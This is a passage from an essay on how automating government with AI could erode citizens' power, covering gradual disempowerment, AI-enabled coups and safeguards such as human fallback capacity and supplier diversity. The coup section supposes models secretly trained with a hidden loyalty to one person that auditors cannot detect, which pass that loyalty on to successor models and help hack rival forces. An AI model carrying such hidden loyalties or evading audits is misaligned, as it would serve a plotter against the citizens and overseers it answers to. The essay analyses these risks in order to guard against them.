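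Such a monitor would itself be powerful. An agency that could both track and change what the public reads might protect debate, but it might also censor it. The danger would be smaller if one body published the patterns and a court or legislature decided what to do about them. The danger is small for decisions about benefits, where the monitor would mainly compare refusal rates.

### When institutions no longer need people

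Even if every agency's software works as intended, the government as a whole could gradually stop serving its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets have served people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and markets have also needed people's work and cooperation, which gave them an incentive to keep people educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, that incentive would weaken.

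Governments need taxes, which come largely from people's work. They also need officials and judges to apply the law, and soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they control. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to these needs. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

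Suppose a government collects £1,000 billion a year in taxes, £700 billion of it from workers. If all the workers went on strike for a month, the government would lose about £58 billion. If AI companies later paid £900 billion and workers £100 billion, the same strike would cost the government about £8 billion.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and governments that insist on slower human decisions may lose ground to those that don't, so each has a reason to automate further. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people could be richer than ever and still lose influence. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping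 this.

### Would people still have enough power?

No modern government could pay pensions for long without computers and electricity, and democracy has survived this dependence on machines. But people have had to build, run and repair the machines, which gave workers such as power grid engineers more bargaining power. Machines that make those engineers replaceable would reduce that power.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most no longer work, yet governments protect their pensions because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite decades of large oil revenues. Established political rights can evidently survive when a government depends less on some citizens economically or has another source of money. But most adults in these societies still work, so neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone did.

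Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The people running governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop before they lost control, and well-aligned AI would advise them truthfully. He therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than humans losing it altogether. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and incompetent humans.

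If a few owners and officials ruled, most citizens would still lose their share in collective decisions. Davidson's point about time is stronger, since Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, after one pilot. But a city can go back to caseworkers only while it still has some. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, though the King doesn't decide how the government spends them. But kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, so their history is weak evidence that rulers would lose power without noticing.

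Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, describing feedback that makes matters worse but neglecting feedback that would slow the process. New machines have often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which would make a single global outcome less likely. Yet the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and the screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore likely to work best before people have been fully replaced.

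Courts, elections and competition would also remain, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution can corrupt another as easily as correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Competition may even push countries to automate faster.

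*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to check the power of large technology companies and their AI. The SyRI ruling is some evidence against this sweeping claim, although it restrained a government, not a technology company.

Courts and elections still depend on people to enforce their results. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) draws on the political scientist Barry Weingast's theory that a constitution binds rulers only if citizens are willing and able to act together against violations. A ruler can punish or ignore a person who resists alone. The constitution defines what counts as a violation, which helps people know when others are likely to resist too.

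### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing soldiers, officials and workers with AI would remove an essential check on rulers. With enough capable machines, one person could command an army, run the ministries and withstand a general strike without persuading anyone to cooperate.

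A head of state could insist that military AI follow their orders, and leave it unclear what the AI should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to serve them personally, and those systems could build the same loyalty into models they help design. A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack other forces. Controlling part of the army could be enough to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

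Civilian agencies have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent's tax return audited while leaving supporters alone. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with AI would be especially dangerous, because their job is to check the executive.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard against coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders might be more dependable, and Forethought recommends training them to follow the law. But in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law requires, and auditors may not be able to detect a model's hidden loyalty. A plotter also has to persuade many different human soldiers, whereas an argument that convinced one copy of a model might convince every copy.

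The coup argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, and its military version depends on machines being able to replace soldiers. A council that automates parking permits does little to bring about either condition.

### Keeping the power to take decisions back

An expiry date ends a delegation unless the legislature renews it. The FCC's power to auction radio spectrum lapsed in 2023, when Congress failed to agree on an extension. The Patriot Act of 2001 also set an end date for several new surveillance powers, but Congress later made most of them permanent. If a legislature had nobody who could take over its software's work, it too would have to choose between losing the service and renewing the delegation without much scrutiny.

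An office that automates its decisions has more options if it keeps some human capacity. Suppose deciding a claim costs £40 by hand and £2 by machine, so automating a million claims saves £38 million. Leaving a random 5 percent with caseworkers would give up £1.9 million of that. The office would keep people who know the work and can train others, and it could compare their decisions with the machine's. The claimants in that 5 percent might have to wait longer.

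A drill tests whether those people could take over. An office might work without its software for a week each year, accepting slower payments and more mistakes, and start with decisions that are easy to correct. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The Finnish accountants had no such practice and discovered what they had forgotten only after the software was gone.

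Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to leave one of them, though each extra system costs money to test and maintain. Privacy International notes that the Pentagon has offered contracts to several AI companies, including Google and xAI. Forethought wants military AI to come from more than one developer. Systems from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. An agency should therefore check whether two models fail on the same inputs before treating one as a backup for the other.

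Public registers can show how many decisions depend on one supplier, if agencies fill them in. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but public bodies had published only 33 by January 2025. Agencies can also promise too much in an entry, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check. Entries would be more useful if they listed the underlying model and the date staff last ran the service without it, although those details could help an attacker choose a target. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how complex legislation becomes and what part AI plays in legal processes, policy and the security forces.

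Limits on delegating the use of force to AI may be the hardest to maintain. Forethought proposes that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, and judges might have a veto. But these checks would slow command, which could lose a battle, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit their use of AI may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination. Limits are easier to introduce in policing, because a country that keeps human officers to make arrests spends more and acts more slowly but is not much more vulnerable to a foreign army.
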